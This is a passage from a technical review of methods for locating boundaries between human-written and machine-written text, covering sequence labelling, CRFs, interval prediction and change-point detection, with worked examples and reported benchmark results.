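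Many datasets also place the boundary between sentences, which leaves far fewer possible positions and makes it safe to average over a whole sentence. The edited suggestions in CoAuthor don't follow this rule. The SemEval organisers also dropped it, but they kept the order of authors fixed.

The last assumption is that the model had only the preceding text when it wrote, as in a continuation. A detector that computes each token's probability from the preceding tokens then works under nearly the same conditions as the generator did, which should make machine tokens look as predictable as possible. But if a writer asks for a paragraph to fit between two existing ones, the model can choose words that prepare for what follows. Those words may look less predictable to a detector that uses only the preceding text.

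These datasets also contain no human writing after the machine text. In CoAuthor, writers continued after the machine's suggestions and built on them. One writer accepted a sentence that introduced a "Dr. John" and then made him part of the plot. In stories, writers later reused 20% of the new names from suggestions they had accepted. A program that has learned to treat a new name or subject as the start of machine text will keep finding that name or subject after the person resumes writing.

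### One split in a text with two boundaries

Suppose a program looks for one boundary in a document that has two. A person wrote sentences 1 to 4, a machine wrote 5 to 8, and the person wrote 9 to 12. In this example the detector is perfect, so it gives every human sentence a score of 0 and every machine sentence a score of 1. The program tries each possible split and compares the average scores before and after it.

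| Split after sentence | Average before | Average after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

The largest differences are at the two true boundaries, but the program can choose only one. If it assumes that the person came first, it splits after sentence 4, where the average rises, and labels the remaining eight sentences as machine text, although four of them are human. In the middle of the document, both sides average one third, so a program that checked only there would detect no change, even though a third of the text is machine-written.

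The second boundary also weakens the evidence for the first. If the machine had written all of sentences 5 to 12, the difference after sentence 4 would have been 1 instead of 0.5. If the person had written 32 sentences after the machine passage, the difference would have been only 4/36, or about 0.11. Real sentence scores are noisy enough to hide a difference that small, so methods for finding several boundaries also compare shorter stretches.

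### When one boundary is a reasonable assumption

Some people do use a model the way one-boundary datasets assume. *NIRVANA* (Jelson, Jang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 77 American college students writing a short essay with ChatGPT available in the same window, which they could use freely or ignore. Most of the essays were almost entirely human or almost entirely machine text. Twenty-six contained no machine words, 14 were pasted in nearly whole, and only 15 were a fairly even mixture.

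Some students in this last group drafted most of the essay themselves and then pasted in a conclusion that ChatGPT wrote from their draft. Such an essay has one boundary, with the human text first, and the model had only the preceding text as input. Others in the group pasted in generated text and then revised it, which can produce many boundaries. Jelson and colleagues measured the share of human words in each essay, not the number of boundaries, so we can't tell from their results how common each pattern was. Zeng and colleagues also expect a single boundary when students have a model finish an assignment so they can spend as little effort as possible.

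One-boundary texts are useful for experiments even when unrealistic. Researchers can change the generator while keeping the human openings the same, as Kushnareva and colleagues did, and they can make thousands of these texts. AITDNA, by contrast, has 362 texts, after Dycke and colleagues discarded any in which the writer had pasted more than 60 characters from outside the editor.

A teacher with only the finished essay usually doesn't know which way the student worked, and a program that always reports one boundary will report one in either case. Zeng and colleagues recommend estimating the average segment length before choosing a method, and using segmentation only when the segments are long. They did not determine whether a program can make that estimate from the text alone.

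## How do trained models label every sentence or word?

In sequence labelling, a program labels each sentence or word as human or machine, and a boundary falls wherever the label changes. This works without knowing in advance how many boundaries a document has or how long its segments are. Researchers train these programs on mixed texts whose authorship they already know.

The program reads a whole text and represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects the word and its surroundings. It converts each list into a "human" score and a "machine" score, then assigns the label with the higher score. During training, an algorithm compares the program's output with the correct labels and adjusts the program's internal weights to reduce errors. The weights stay fixed when the program labels a new document. To label a whole sentence, the program can use the most common label among its words.

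### Labels from word probabilities

*SeqXGPT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) computes the log-probabilities described earlier under four openly available models (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and LLaMA). The models split text into different tokens, so it matches the tokens to whole words, giving each word four numbers, one from each model. Over a whole text, these numbers form four wavy lines, which the researchers compare to sound waves.

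SeqXGPT processes these lines in two stages. A convolutional network combines the numbers for five neighbouring words at a time in its first layer and three neighbouring results at a time in each of the next four, so each final result depends on 13 consecutive words. Attention layers then update each word's representation using every other word in the text. Both stages were necessary for identifying whether a person or one of five models wrote each sentence. The full system reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) of 0.96. Without attention the score fell to 0.57, and without convolution the program labelled every sentence as human.

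SeqXGPT's elaborate design made little difference when the task was only to separate human from machine writing. It scored 0.953, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa that saw one sentence at a time scored 0.951. The probabilities SeqXGPT uses were more useful on texts unlike the training data, where it scored 0.93 at naming the source and the same kind of RoBERTa scored 0.35.

None of this tested the program on several boundaries, because each of the 30,000 mixed texts consisted of one to three human sentences followed by a machine continuation. Wang and colleagues also tried the programs on 200 documents written entirely by people. A RoBERTa model that labelled whole texts word by word recognised only 36.5% of them as human, while one that saw single sentences recognised 92%. The researchers attribute this to the training data, in which human writing came only from the openings of documents. A program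 that sees the whole text can learn that human writing stops after a few sentences, which would explain the gap. However, SeqXGPT also reads whole texts and recognised 93.5%, so the mistake is avoidable.

### Scoring whole sequences of labels

The programs above take the surrounding text into account but still choose each label separately. A conditional random field, or CRF, chooses all the labels together. It adds a score for each pair of neighbouring labels and looks for the sequence with the highest total. In the version that Teja and colleagues used for sentence-level segmentation, the score of a sequence of labels y for a text x is

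S(x, y) = Σₜ ψ(yₜ, x, t) + Σₜ φ(yₜ, yₜ₊₁, x)

Here ψ measures how well label yₜ fits unit t, and φ measures how plausible it is for label yₜ₊₁ to follow label yₜ. The probability of the sequence is

P(y | x) = exp S(x, y) / Σ exp S(x, y′)

where the sum in the denominator runs over every possible sequence y′. Training adjusts both kinds of score to make the correct sequences more probable.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SenFlow*, found that their trained CRF favoured repeating a label over switching by about 2.5 to 1. That ratio is enough to correct a mistake in a short example. Suppose that a person wrote sentences 1 to 3, a machine wrote 4 and 5, and a classifier gives the five sentences these probabilities of being machine text:

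0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8

Labelling each sentence separately gives H M H M M, with a wrong label at sentence 2 and three boundaries instead of one. The CRF multiplies the probabilities of the chosen labels, then multiplies the result by 2.5 for every repeated label. (Multiplying these weights is equivalent to adding their logarithms, as in the formula.)

| Sequence | Product of label probabilities | Repeated labels | Total |
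|---|---|---|---|
| H M H M M | 0.363 | 1 | 0.91 |
| H M M M M | 0.091 | 3 | 1.42 |
| H H H M M | 0.156 | 3 | 2.43 |
| H H H H H | 0.004 | 4 | 0.17 |

The correct sequence scores highest, and the other 28 sequences all score below 1. The stray label disappears because the evidence for it is only 0.7 against 0.3, while the two extra switches lower the score by a factor of 6.25. The true boundary remains because the evidence for sentences 4 and 5 is strong. The scores for all 32 sequences add up to about 7.5, so the top sequence has a probability of only 0.32. A user who sees only the final labels cannot see this uncertainty.

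Longer documents have too many possible sequences to list. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one by keeping only two candidates at each sentence, the best sequence so far that ends in H and the best that ends in M. In the example, H H H has a total of 1.35 after sentence 3 and H M H has 0.50. Both end in H, so any continuation adds the same amount to both totals, and the algorithm can discard H M H.

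The same preference for repeated labels can also remove a real segment. If a writer accepts one machine sentence in the middle of human text, the classifier has to give that sentence a probability above 0.86 of being machine-written to overcome the factor of 6.25. Many machine segments in CoAuthor are about one sentence long. A CRF learns the strength of this preference from its training texts, so one trained on long segments will tend to remove short ones.

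CRFs are popular, but it is less clear whether they improve results. Teja and colleagues' best system combined DeBERTa, a layer that processes the sequence in both directions, and a CRF. Its average error on the SemEval texts was 8.47 words. Replacing the CRF with two older sequence models raised the error to 22.19 and 26.73 words, but they did not test a plain classifier that chooses each label separately. Better training settings alone had reduced the CRF system's error from 19.85 words to 8.47. On data from the same competition, Qu and Meng had found that adding a CRF layer to Longformer made it worse.

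Luo and colleagues provide more favourable evidence. They had two 2025 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, replace about 30% of the sentences in 16,000 news articles and biomedical texts, in one to three separate blocks. Their system, SenFlow, passes information between nearby sentences, and between sentences with similar representations, before a CRF chooses the labels. They compared it with SenDetEX, a 2025 system that classifies each sentence separately. SenDetEX combines token probabilities and the model's uncertainty at each token with representations of regenerated text. When both were trained on the same data, SenFlow had an average macro-F1 of 0.940 and SenDetEX 0.924. Fast-DetectGPT, applied to single sentences with a fixed threshold, scored 0.581.

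The advantage over earlier methods grew to about four points when Luo and colleagues trained on one kind of text and tested on the other. They credit the links between sentences. But they had inserted the machine text in blocks, which favours a method based on the assumption that neighbouring sentences share an author. Every document also contained machine text, so the scores don't measure false alarms in fully human documents. The inserted sentences, especially DeepSeek's, differed in length from the human ones around them, so part of the accuracy may come from length, a clue that a different prompt would remove.

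### Finding boundaries or passages directly

A program can also look for boundaries directly, without labeling each sentence. TriBERT, which Zeng and colleagues tested on school essays, averages the sentence representations on either side of each gap between sentences and compares the two averages, called prototypes. The researchers trained it on sets of three sentences, two by the same kind of author and one by the other, to move the representations of the matching pair closer together and push the third away. Without this training, the method did only slightly better than random guessing. A large distance between prototypes indicates a change of author but not which side a machine wrote, so a separate classifier has to decide that.

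The collection has 7,488 essays with one boundary, 6,429 with two and 3,219 with three. To make the essays with three boundaries, the researchers had ChatGPT write a middle section, then removed part of the human opening or ending and had ChatGPT replace that too. Essays could begin with either human or ChatGPT text, and ChatGPT wrote 65% of the sentences.

The best number of sentences to average was four for texts with one boundary, two for texts with two, and one for texts with three. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, H H H M M (H for human, M for machine), only one of the four neighbouring pairs mixes authors, while in another, H M H M H, all four do. But a user has to choose how many sentences to average before knowing how many boundaries there are.

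*GigaCheck* avoids this choice by borrowing a method from computer vision. It predicts an interval around each machine-written passage, much as object-detection programs predict a box around each object in a photograph. Mistral-7B, an openly available language model, computes a representation of every token. A second network starts with a fixed number of trial intervals and adjusts them in several steps. For each interval, it outputs a confidence score, a centre c and a width w, with c and w measured as shares of the document's length. The interval runs from c − w/2 to c + w/2, and the program drops intervals with low confidence.

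In a text of 1,000 characters, a machine passage from character 400 to 700 has a centre c = 0.55 and a width w = 0.30, both measured as fractions of the text's length. If the program predicts a centre of 0.54 and the correct width, both boundaries are ten characters early, but the passage is still marked as one continuous span. In training, the algorithm pairs each true passage with one predicted interval and penalises errors in the interval's position and size. GigaCheck used one candidate interval for the RoFT passages, which have at most one machine segment, and 18 for the essays.

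The table shows the scores on the essays, using the F1 based on three guesses.

| Method | 1 boundary | 2 boundaries | 3 boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible with three guesses | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| BERT, each sentence separately | 0.398 | 0.601 | 0.730 |
| Prototypes of one sentence | 0.430 | 0.646 | 0.752 |
| Prototypes of two sentences | 0.455 | 0.692 | 0.622 |
| GigaCheck | 0.444 | 0.693 | 0.801 |
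| DeBERTa with a CRF | 0.695 | 0.846 | 0.878 |

On three-boundary essays, GigaCheck scored much higher than two-sentence prototypes but only 0.05 higher than one-sentence prototypes. Its main advantage is that one setting works for all three groups. The last row comes from Teja and colleagues, and its first two scores are higher than is possible with three guesses. Their system must have made fewer guesses on those essays, so those two scores are not comparable with the others. The three-boundary column is the fairest comparison, and the CRF system leads there too.

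### Labels for single words

In essays with inserted passages, the boundaries fall cleanly between sentences. *HACo-Det* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built a harder collection by having four models paraphrase parts of 11,200 human texts. The texts averaged 3,934 words, with about four paraphrased passages each. A word in a paraphrase was labelled human (H) if it appeared in the same tense in the original passage, and machine (M) otherwise. If a model turned "The team finished the work quickly" into "The group completed the work fast", the labels would be H M M H H M, with three boundaries in six words.

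Su and colleagues first adapted detectors that rely on numerical measures such as token probability, choosing the best threshold for each on the training data. The detectors had a mean F1 of 0.462 across words and sentences, about the same as random labels (0.465). The poor word labels are unsurprising, since a single token's score carries so little information. The detectors labelled each sentence by majority vote among these unreliable word labels, and the sentence labels were little better.

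A fine-tuned DeBERTa scored 0.831 for words and 0.966 for sentences. Finding a paraphrased passage was evidently much easier than finding the new words inside it. The word score may overstate how well DeBERTa recognises authorship, because it can learn which words paraphrasing usually preserves, such as "the". SeqXGPT, retrained on the same texts, scored 0.513 for words and 0.674 for sentences. Training only DeBERTa's final classifier, while keeping its original representations, lowered its scores to 0.571 and 0.597, so most of its success depended on adapting the whole model to this data. DeBERTa also did better when it was given longer stretches of text at once, which is a problem for long documents that have to be processed in pieces.

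A program can estimate roughly how much of a text is machine-written without correctly identifying which words are, so an approximately correct percentage is not evidence that it highlighted the right words. DeBERTa's estimate of the machine-written share was off by an average of 1.8 percentage points. When simple log-probability was used to label words, it distinguished human words from machine words no better than chance, yet its estimate of the share was off by only 10.9 points.

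### Fragmented results

Lekkala, Annepaka and colleagues (2025) built 46,830 mixed texts for *Mixture of Detectors*. Of these, 20,000 began with human text and ended with machine text, 16,955 had the opposite order, and 9,875 had machine sentences scattered among human ones. Because both orders were included, a program could not rely on human text coming first, though 79% of the texts still had only one boundary. DeBERTa with a CRF labelled 98.8% of units correctly, and adding a layer between the two raised this to 98.95%. A program can label nearly every unit correctly and still miss passages, and the researchers did not measure how many passages theirs recovered.

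DAMASHA provides that measure for what appear to be the same texts, combined with two older collections. Teja and colleagues also made copies with misspellings, swapped capitals, invisible characters and similar changes, for a total of 671,013 texts. Their system computes five style features for each token: predictability, part of speech, punctuation, variety of vocabulary and readability. From these it calculates a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the token's representation reaches the CRF.

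One of the weaker versions, based on RoBERTa, labelled 82% of tokens correctly and matched 32% of the true machine passages at the lenient threshold of 0.3. But only 0.5% of the passages it reported matched a true one. If the matches were one-to-one, it reported about 64 passages for every true one. It had a CRF, so a CRF does not guarantee tidy segments.

Even the best version matched only 46% of the true passages, and the disturbances hardly explain this, since it matched just 47% on clean text. Teja and colleagues say that a shift of one or two tokens is enough to make a passage count as wrong, but under their own matching rule this is true only of the shortest passages. If a 100-token prediction is two tokens late, the overlap is 98/102, or 0.96, which passes even their strictest threshold of 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced the share of matched passages only from 46%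 to 37%, so most passages were either located almost perfectly or not matched at all. Missing many short passages would produce this pattern, since they contain few tokens.

They also report 82% on a less strict score, with a threshold of 0.5. Their main results give 44% at the same threshold, and they don't explain the difference clearly enough to justify relying on the higher figure.

### Unfamiliar texts and the cost of labels

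Trained models score highest on texts made in the same way as their training data. On the ChatGPT version of RoFT, GigaCheck found the exact boundary in 68% of passages when it had trained on all four topics, but in about 50% when the topic was new. It still did better on new topics than the perplexity classifier, and far better than RoBERTa. On recipes, where RoBERTa also did poorly, GigaCheck found the boundary only a third of the time.

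Other changes lowered scores less. When Su and colleagues trained DeBERTa on some subjects and tested it on others, its word score ranged from 0.78 to 0.83, compared with 0.83 on familiar subjects. With unfamiliar generators, the score ranged from 0.77 to 0.85. In DAMASHA, leaving out one of three recent generators reduced the share of matched passages from about 45% to between 40% and 44%. The system did worse with unfamiliar disturbances, matching 33% of passages in texts with one kind of disturbance after training only on texts that combined all kinds.

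DeBERTa performed worse on a new way of mixing human and machine text than on a new subject or generator. Su and colleagues trained it on their paraphrased texts and tested it on the continuations from SeqXGPT, then did the reverse, and it transferred poorly both ways. This matters more for real documents than the moderate loss on new subjects, because a teacher or editor rarely knows how a writer used a language model. None of these experiments included text from models released in 2026.

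Training on more realistic texts would help, but those are scarce. Researchers can label millions of words automatically when they insert the machine text themselves, but Zeng and colleagues worried that such texts were too simple and too much alike. Researchers can reliably label documents from real writing sessions only if every edit was recorded, and collections with such records, like CoAuthor, are small. Even with a complete record, they must decide how to label a word that a model kept while rewriting the sentence around it. Su and colleagues describe their rule as one of several possible definitions. A program trained under that rule learns the researchers' definition of authorship along with any real differences in style, and a different definition would require new labels and training.

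## How does change-point detection find several boundaries?

Change-point detection is a group of statistical methods that find where the average level of an ordered series of numbers shifts. Li and colleagues apply it to a document by giving every sentence a detector score and treating the scores, in sentence order, as a time series. Machine text tends to score higher, so the average should rise where a model takes over and fall where the person resumes. Users don't have to specify the number of boundaries in advance. The method needs no labelled mixed texts, though the detector may itself need training to separate human from machine text.

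### Measuring the contrast at a split

Suppose that a program takes an interval, meaning an unbroken run of sentences, and splits it in two. The CUSUM statistic measures how strongly the scores on the two sides differ:

C = √( n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) ) · | m₁ − m₂ |

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sentences before and after the split, and m₁ and m₂ are their average scores. The name is short for "cumulative sum". *A review on minimax rates in change point detection and localisation* (2020) traces the statistic to a 1954 paper by Page.

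The square root makes different splits comparable. If the scores are independent and each has variance v, the difference between the two averages has variance v(n₁ + n₂) / (n₁n₂). Multiplying the difference by the square root makes its variance v, however many sentences are on each side, so the same threshold can be used for every interval. Without the square root, a split that leaves one sentence alone would often show the largest difference because a single score is noisier than an average of many.

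The earlier twelve-sentence text shows why the choice of interval matters. Sentences 5 to 8 are machine text and score 1, and the human sentences around them score 0. The table gives the contrast at the true boundary after sentence 4 for intervals that start at sentence 1 and end at different sentences.

| Interval | Average before the split | Average after the split | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
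| 1 to 9 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.19 |
| 1 to 10 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| 1 to 11 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| 1 to 12 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Over the whole text, no split has a contrast above 0.82. Over the first eight sentences, the same boundary reaches 1.41. The four extra human sentences add data, but they dilute the machine passage and hide the change.

### Taking the narrowest interval

Binary segmentation, the standard way to look for several changes, computes the contrast over the whole series, splits the series where the contrast peaks, and repeats the search in each part. Its first step therefore looks for one change in data that may contain many. In *Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection* (2014), Fryzlewicz gives the example of a series that changes level at positions 130, 150 and 170. The contrast over the whole series peaks near position 100, where there is no change. It peaks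 at the middle change, position 150, when computed over positions 101 to 200 alone.

Nobody knows in advance which interval to examine, so Fryzlewicz proposed drawing many at random. According to *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024), a systematic set of intervals also works, as long as each change very probably lies well inside at least one interval that contains no other change.

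Fryzlewicz's method picks the interval with the largest contrast. Baranowski, Chen and Fryzlewicz replaced this rule in *Narrowest-Over-Threshold Detection of Multiple Change-points and Change-point-like Features* (2016), and Li and colleagues build on their procedure:

1. Draw many random intervals from the document. Li and colleagues drew 200.
2. Compute the CUSUM at every split of every interval, and keep the intervals whose highest value passes a threshold.
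3. Take the narrowest of these and place a boundary at its best split.
4. Repeat the search separately in the text before and after that boundary, and stop when no interval passes.

If the threshold in the example is 1.2, the narrowest intervals that pass have six sentences, three on each side of a true boundary, with a contrast of √(9/6), or 1.22. If the program draws sentences 2 to 7, it places a boundary after sentence 4. The text before that boundary contains only zeros, so no interval there passes. In the text after it, the interval from sentence 6 to sentence 11 passes, and the program places a second boundary after sentence 8. Every remaining interval has a contrast of zero, so the program stops with both boundaries correctly placed. Examining only the whole text would have found neither boundary.

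Choosing the narrowest interval that passes the threshold helps avoid intervals that contain two boundaries. An interval without a boundary contains only noise, which should rarely pass a well-chosen threshold. If every segment is long enough, some interval shorter than the shortest segment will contain one boundary and pass. The narrowest passing interval is no longer than this one, so it cannot contain two boundaries.

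The drawback of this choice is that a short interval contains less evidence. *Data segmentation algorithms* (2020) reports that methods that isolate each change locate changes more accurately but are less able to detect weak ones. The threshold also affects whether a weak change is detected. Li and colleagues set it to √(log N) for a document of N sentences, so it rises slowly with length, because noise has more chances to exceed it in a longer document. For twelve sentences, the threshold is 1.58. The gap between human and machine scores in the example is 1, and it would have to be at least 1.12 for either boundary to pass.

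The boundaries don't show who wrote each segment, so Li and colleagues run the detector again on each whole segment, which gives a steadier score than a single sentence. They then group similar segment scores into two clusters and label the higher-scoring cluster as machine text. This way, they don't need to know in advance what counts as a high score. If the program finds no boundary, it has only one score and must classify the whole document in the ordinary way.

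### Correcting for sentence length

The procedure so far, which Li and colleagues call the vanilla version, gives a three-word sentence the same influence as a forty-word one. Short sentences have noisier scores, so a few of them can make a steady passage look erratic. The four detectors the researchers tested were generally more accurate on longer texts.

Their weighted version gives reliable scores more influence:

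W = √( w₁w₂ / (w₁ + w₂) ) · | m₁ − m₂ |

Now w₁ and w₂ are the total weights of the sentences on each side, and m₁ and m₂ are weighted averages. In theory, the best weight for a sentence is 1 divided by the variance of its score. The program can estimate that variance from the token probabilities or use the sentence's length raised to some power instead. It also measures an interval's width by total weight instead of by the number of sentences.

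A human segment might have sentences of 30, 5 and 25 tokens that score 0.1, 1.2 and 0. The ordinary average is 0.43, nearly halfway to the machine level of 1. Weighting by length lowers it to 0.15, and weighting by squared length lowers it to 0.08, so the short sentence has little effect on the average.

Squared length worked better than length as a weight in Li and colleagues' tests on stories with one boundary, although length should be the best weight if variance is inversely proportional to it. For text by Claude Haiku 4.5, WindowDiff was 0.36 with equal weights, 0.32 with length and 0.25 with squared length. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 0.45, 0.41 and 0.37. Squared length may do better because the detector scores each sentence without the text before it. *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that token scores are much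 less reliable at early positions, which make up most of a short sentence.

Giving short sentences less weight corrects for noisy scores but not for scores that are wrong on average. In *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), scores for human writing vary more as texts get shorter, but their average can also shift with length. If it does, a page of clipped dialogue could have a different average score from the description around it, even though one person wrote both.

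A third, generalized version joins all the sentences on each side of a split and runs the detector on the joined text. This gives the detector more context and makes long sentences count for more. But the program has to score a new piece of text for almost every split it considers. A document of 20 sentences has 210 possible runs of consecutive sentences, while the other two versions only need to score the 20 individual sentences. Li and colleagues prove that, for certain detectors, the generalized and weighted versions give identical results if each token's probability does not depend on earlier sentences. In real language models it does, so the results can differ. The published comparisons cover only the vanilla and weighted versions.

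### How precise the boundaries can be

Li and colleagues prove limits on how far a predicted boundary can be from the true one. Let μₘ and μₕ be the average scores of machine and human sentences, let σ² be the largest variance of any sentence's score (strictly, a closely related measure of spread), and let δ be the probability of failure one is willing to accept. If every segment is long enough, the vanilla method has a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding the right number of boundaries and placing each one so that

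| predicted position − true position | ≤ A · σ² · log(N/δ) / (μₘ − μₕ)²

The error is measured in sentences, and A is a constant that does not depend on the document. The limit on the error grows in proportion to the variance and shrinks with the square of the gap between the two averages, so halving the gap quadruples the limit. Document length matters much less. With δ at 0.05, going from 50 sentences to 500 raises the limit by only a third.

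The condition on segment length has a similar form. If Δ is the number of sentences in the shortest segment, the proof requires

(μₘ − μₕ)² · Δ ≥ c · σ² · log(N/δ)

where c is another constant. Halving the gap thus also quadruples the length a segment must have before the guarantee applies. If four sentences were enough against an older generator, a newer one whose scores lie half as far from human scores would need segments of sixteen. Because the proof doesn't give values for the constants, an editor cannot use it to calculate a margin of error for a particular document.

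For the weighted method, the limit is

Σ 1/σᵢ² ≤ A · log(N/δ) / (μₘ − μₕ)²

where the sum covers the sentences between the true and predicted boundaries, and σᵢ² is the variance of each one's score. If variance is inversely proportional to length, the left side is proportional to the number of tokens between the two positions. A boundary among long sentences may therefore be off by fewer sentences than one among short sentences. In the vanilla limit, one very noisy sentence anywhere in the document raises the possible error at every boundary. The weighted limit depends only on the sentences near the boundary in question.

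No other method can do fundamentally better with the same scores. Li and colleagues prove this for a text with one boundary. Whatever method one uses, some case that fits the assumptions will produce an error of about h sentences, where

Σ 1/σᵢ² = c′ · log(1/δ) / (μₘ − μₕ)²

with the sum running over h sentences beside the boundary and c′ a constant. The proof compares two possible documents whose boundaries are h sentences apart. Only the scores of those h sentences can distinguish them, and when h is small, noise hides the difference. For a suitable choice of δ, this lower limit matches the weighted method's upper limit except for the constants, a property that statisticians call minimax optimality. The result takes the detector as fixed. A better detector can widen the gap or reduce the noise and so make smaller errors possible, but a cleverer way of splitting the same scores can improve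 only the constant.

Every version of these guarantees assumes that all human sentences in the document share one average score and all machine sentences share another. The guarantees also assume that segments are long enough, that extreme scores are rare, and that each sentence has a single author, which is not true of some documents that Lu and colleagues study. The basic proofs further assume that scores are independent and that their variances are known, but Li and colleagues relax both requirements. They allow neighbouring scores to depend on one another if the dependence fades with distance. They also allow the variances to be estimated, although estimates that are off by up to 50% triple the limit on the error.

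### Tests with one boundary

For their main experiment, Li and colleagues took 100 human documents from each of three collections (encyclopedia passages, news articles and stories) and had language models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, regenerate part of each one, with the boundary at a random position. They compared their methods with five alternatives. Four ran on all three collections: labelling each sentence separately, voting among neighbouring sentences, TextTiling (the topic method described earlier), and asking the generating model which sentences a machine wrote. The fifth, a detector called PaLD, needed so much computing that they ran it only on the encyclopedia passages, where it had a WindowDiff of 0.49 and a count error of −1.53. Their WindowDiff differs slightly from the version defined earlier because it averages the size of the difference in each window instead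 of counting the windows that differ, so it can exceed 1.

The table covers the methods tested on all three collections and gives WindowDiff, with the count error in brackets.

| Method | Encyclopedia | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.49 (−0.53) | 0.60 (−6.26) | 0.59 (−6.87) |
| TextTiling | 0.29 (1.00) | 0.31 (1.00) | 0.31 (1.00) |
| Each sentence separately | 0.24 (−0.91) | 0.70 (−6.84) | 0.91 (−12.49) |
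| Voting | 0.29 (0.00) | 0.10 (−0.34) | 0.42 (−2.41) |
| Vanilla change-point | 0.20 (0.22) | 0.10 (−1.09) | 0.28 (−1.02) |
| Weighted change-point | 0.19 (0.01) | 0.10 (−1.69) | 0.28 (−2.60) |

TextTiling found no boundaries, so its row shows the score for reporting none. Compared with that baseline, the change-point methods did much better on news, moderately better on encyclopedia passages and only slightly better on stories. On news, voting had the same WindowDiff and a better count. The weighted method had no clear advantage over the vanilla one, and on stories it reported more false boundaries. The weak results from direct questioning provide little evidence about today's strongest models, because both named generators are small models from 2025.

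Li and colleagues also built texts from paragraphs and scored each paragraph as one unit. In the simplest texts every paragraph had one sentence, and in the most varied they had between one and eight. The weighted method did better than the vanilla one, and its advantage grew with the variation in length, as the theory predicts.

The threshold strongly affected how many boundaries the program found. On one-boundary stories by Claude Haiku 4.5, the average count error was −0.80 at a threshold of 1 and 0.50 at a threshold of 2, although WindowDiff hardly changed (0.25 and 0.26). For GPT-5-mini, the best (lowest) WindowDiff was 0.29, at a threshold of 4, where the program found almost no boundaries and the count error was 0.99.

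When the researchers deliberately altered the texts, the detected positions became unreliable even where the number of boundaries was right on average. In one test, they swapped two adjacent words in every machine sentence. In another, they had a model paraphrase the human sentences but still counted them as human. The weighted method's average count error was at or near zero on all three collections, but its WindowDiff was between 0.35 and 0.42. If these texts had one boundary each, like those in the main experiment, reporting no boundary would have given a similar or better WindowDiff.

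### Tests with several boundaries

Li and colleagues tested the method on several boundaries by dividing stories into equal segments and having a model write every other one, starting with the second. A text with eight boundaries therefore had nine segments, five human and four machine.

The table again gives WindowDiff with the count error in brackets. The column for reporting no boundaries is a calculation, not one of their results. With the usual window, a program that reports no boundaries scores about K / (2K + 1) on a text with K boundaries.

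| Generator and true boundaries | Reporting none | Voting | Vanilla | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 1 | 0.33 (1) | 0.38 (−1.23) | 0.31 (−1.73) | 0.26 (−1.11) |
| Claude, 2 | 0.40 (2) | 0.45 (−2.19) | 0.33 (−2.81) | 0.29 (−1.01) |
| Claude, 3 | 0.43 (3) | 0.46 (−2.78) | 0.31 (−2.90) | 0.31 (−1.13) |
| Claude, 5 | 0.45 (5) | 0.38 (−2.71) | 0.32 (−3.35) | 0.33 (−0.91) |
| Claude, 8 | 0.47 (8) | 0.33 (−2.56) | 0.33 (−1.22) | 0.33 (0.68) |
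| GPT-5-mini, 1 | 0.33 (1) | 0.40 (−0.50) | 0.41 (−0.47) | 0.39 (−0.88) |
| GPT-5-mini, 2 | 0.40 (2) | 0.47 (−0.28) | 0.50 (−1.64) | 0.41 (0.05) |
| GPT-5-mini, 3 | 0.43 (3) | 0.46 (0.86) | 0.51 (−2.01) | 0.43 (0.24) |
| GPT-5-mini, 5 | 0.45 (5) | 0.82 (−7.60) | 0.51 (−1.52) | 0.44 (0.76) |
| GPT-5-mini, 8 | 0.47 (8) | 0.65 (−6.39) | 0.46 (0.65) | 0.43 (1.91) |

The change-point methods reported far fewer false boundaries than labelling each sentence separately. On Claude texts with three boundaries, separate labelling reported about 18 too many, while the weighted method reported about one too many. The weighted method's WindowDiff error on Claude texts was also lower than the score for reporting no boundaries, by 0.07 with one boundary and by 0.14 with eight.

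On GPT-5-mini texts, the same method did little better than reporting no boundaries. Its average count was often nearly right, so it must have misplaced many boundaries or made counting errors that cancelled out. As the lower limit on the error implies, combining scores from neighbouring sentences cannot make up for scores that hardly differ between the two authors.

Equal segments also make the test easier, because no passage is much shorter than the rest. CoAuthor, a collection of stories and essays that people wrote with GPT-3, is harder in this respect. Li and colleagues labelled its sentences as human, machine or collaborative, and sorted the segments into three clusters instead of two. The vanilla and weighted methods both scored a WindowDiff of 0.36. SegFormer, trained on 60% of the sessions, scored 0.39, voting scored 0.51, and separate labelling scored 0.70. Reporting no boundaries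 would probably have scored between 0.4 and 0.5.

On CoAuthor, where texts have roughly ten boundaries between sentences, the change-point methods reported about 2.7 too few on average. They still matched or beat a model trained on the same kind of data, even though many CoAuthor segments are only a sentence or two long and so are unlikely to meet the condition in the proofs. However, the gap between human and machine text may be smaller for models newer than GPT-3.

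### When averages drift

A change-point method detects a shift in the scores, but a change of author is only one possible cause. *CrisisFake* (2026) lists domain, platform, length, generator and editing among the factors that change the distribution of detector scores. Applying the same threshold to different collections shows how large these effects can be. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), eight detectors had thresholds that wrongly flagged at most 5% of human texts in one collection. In another collection, the same thresholds wrongly flagged between 3.87% and 30.20% of human texts, depending on the detector.

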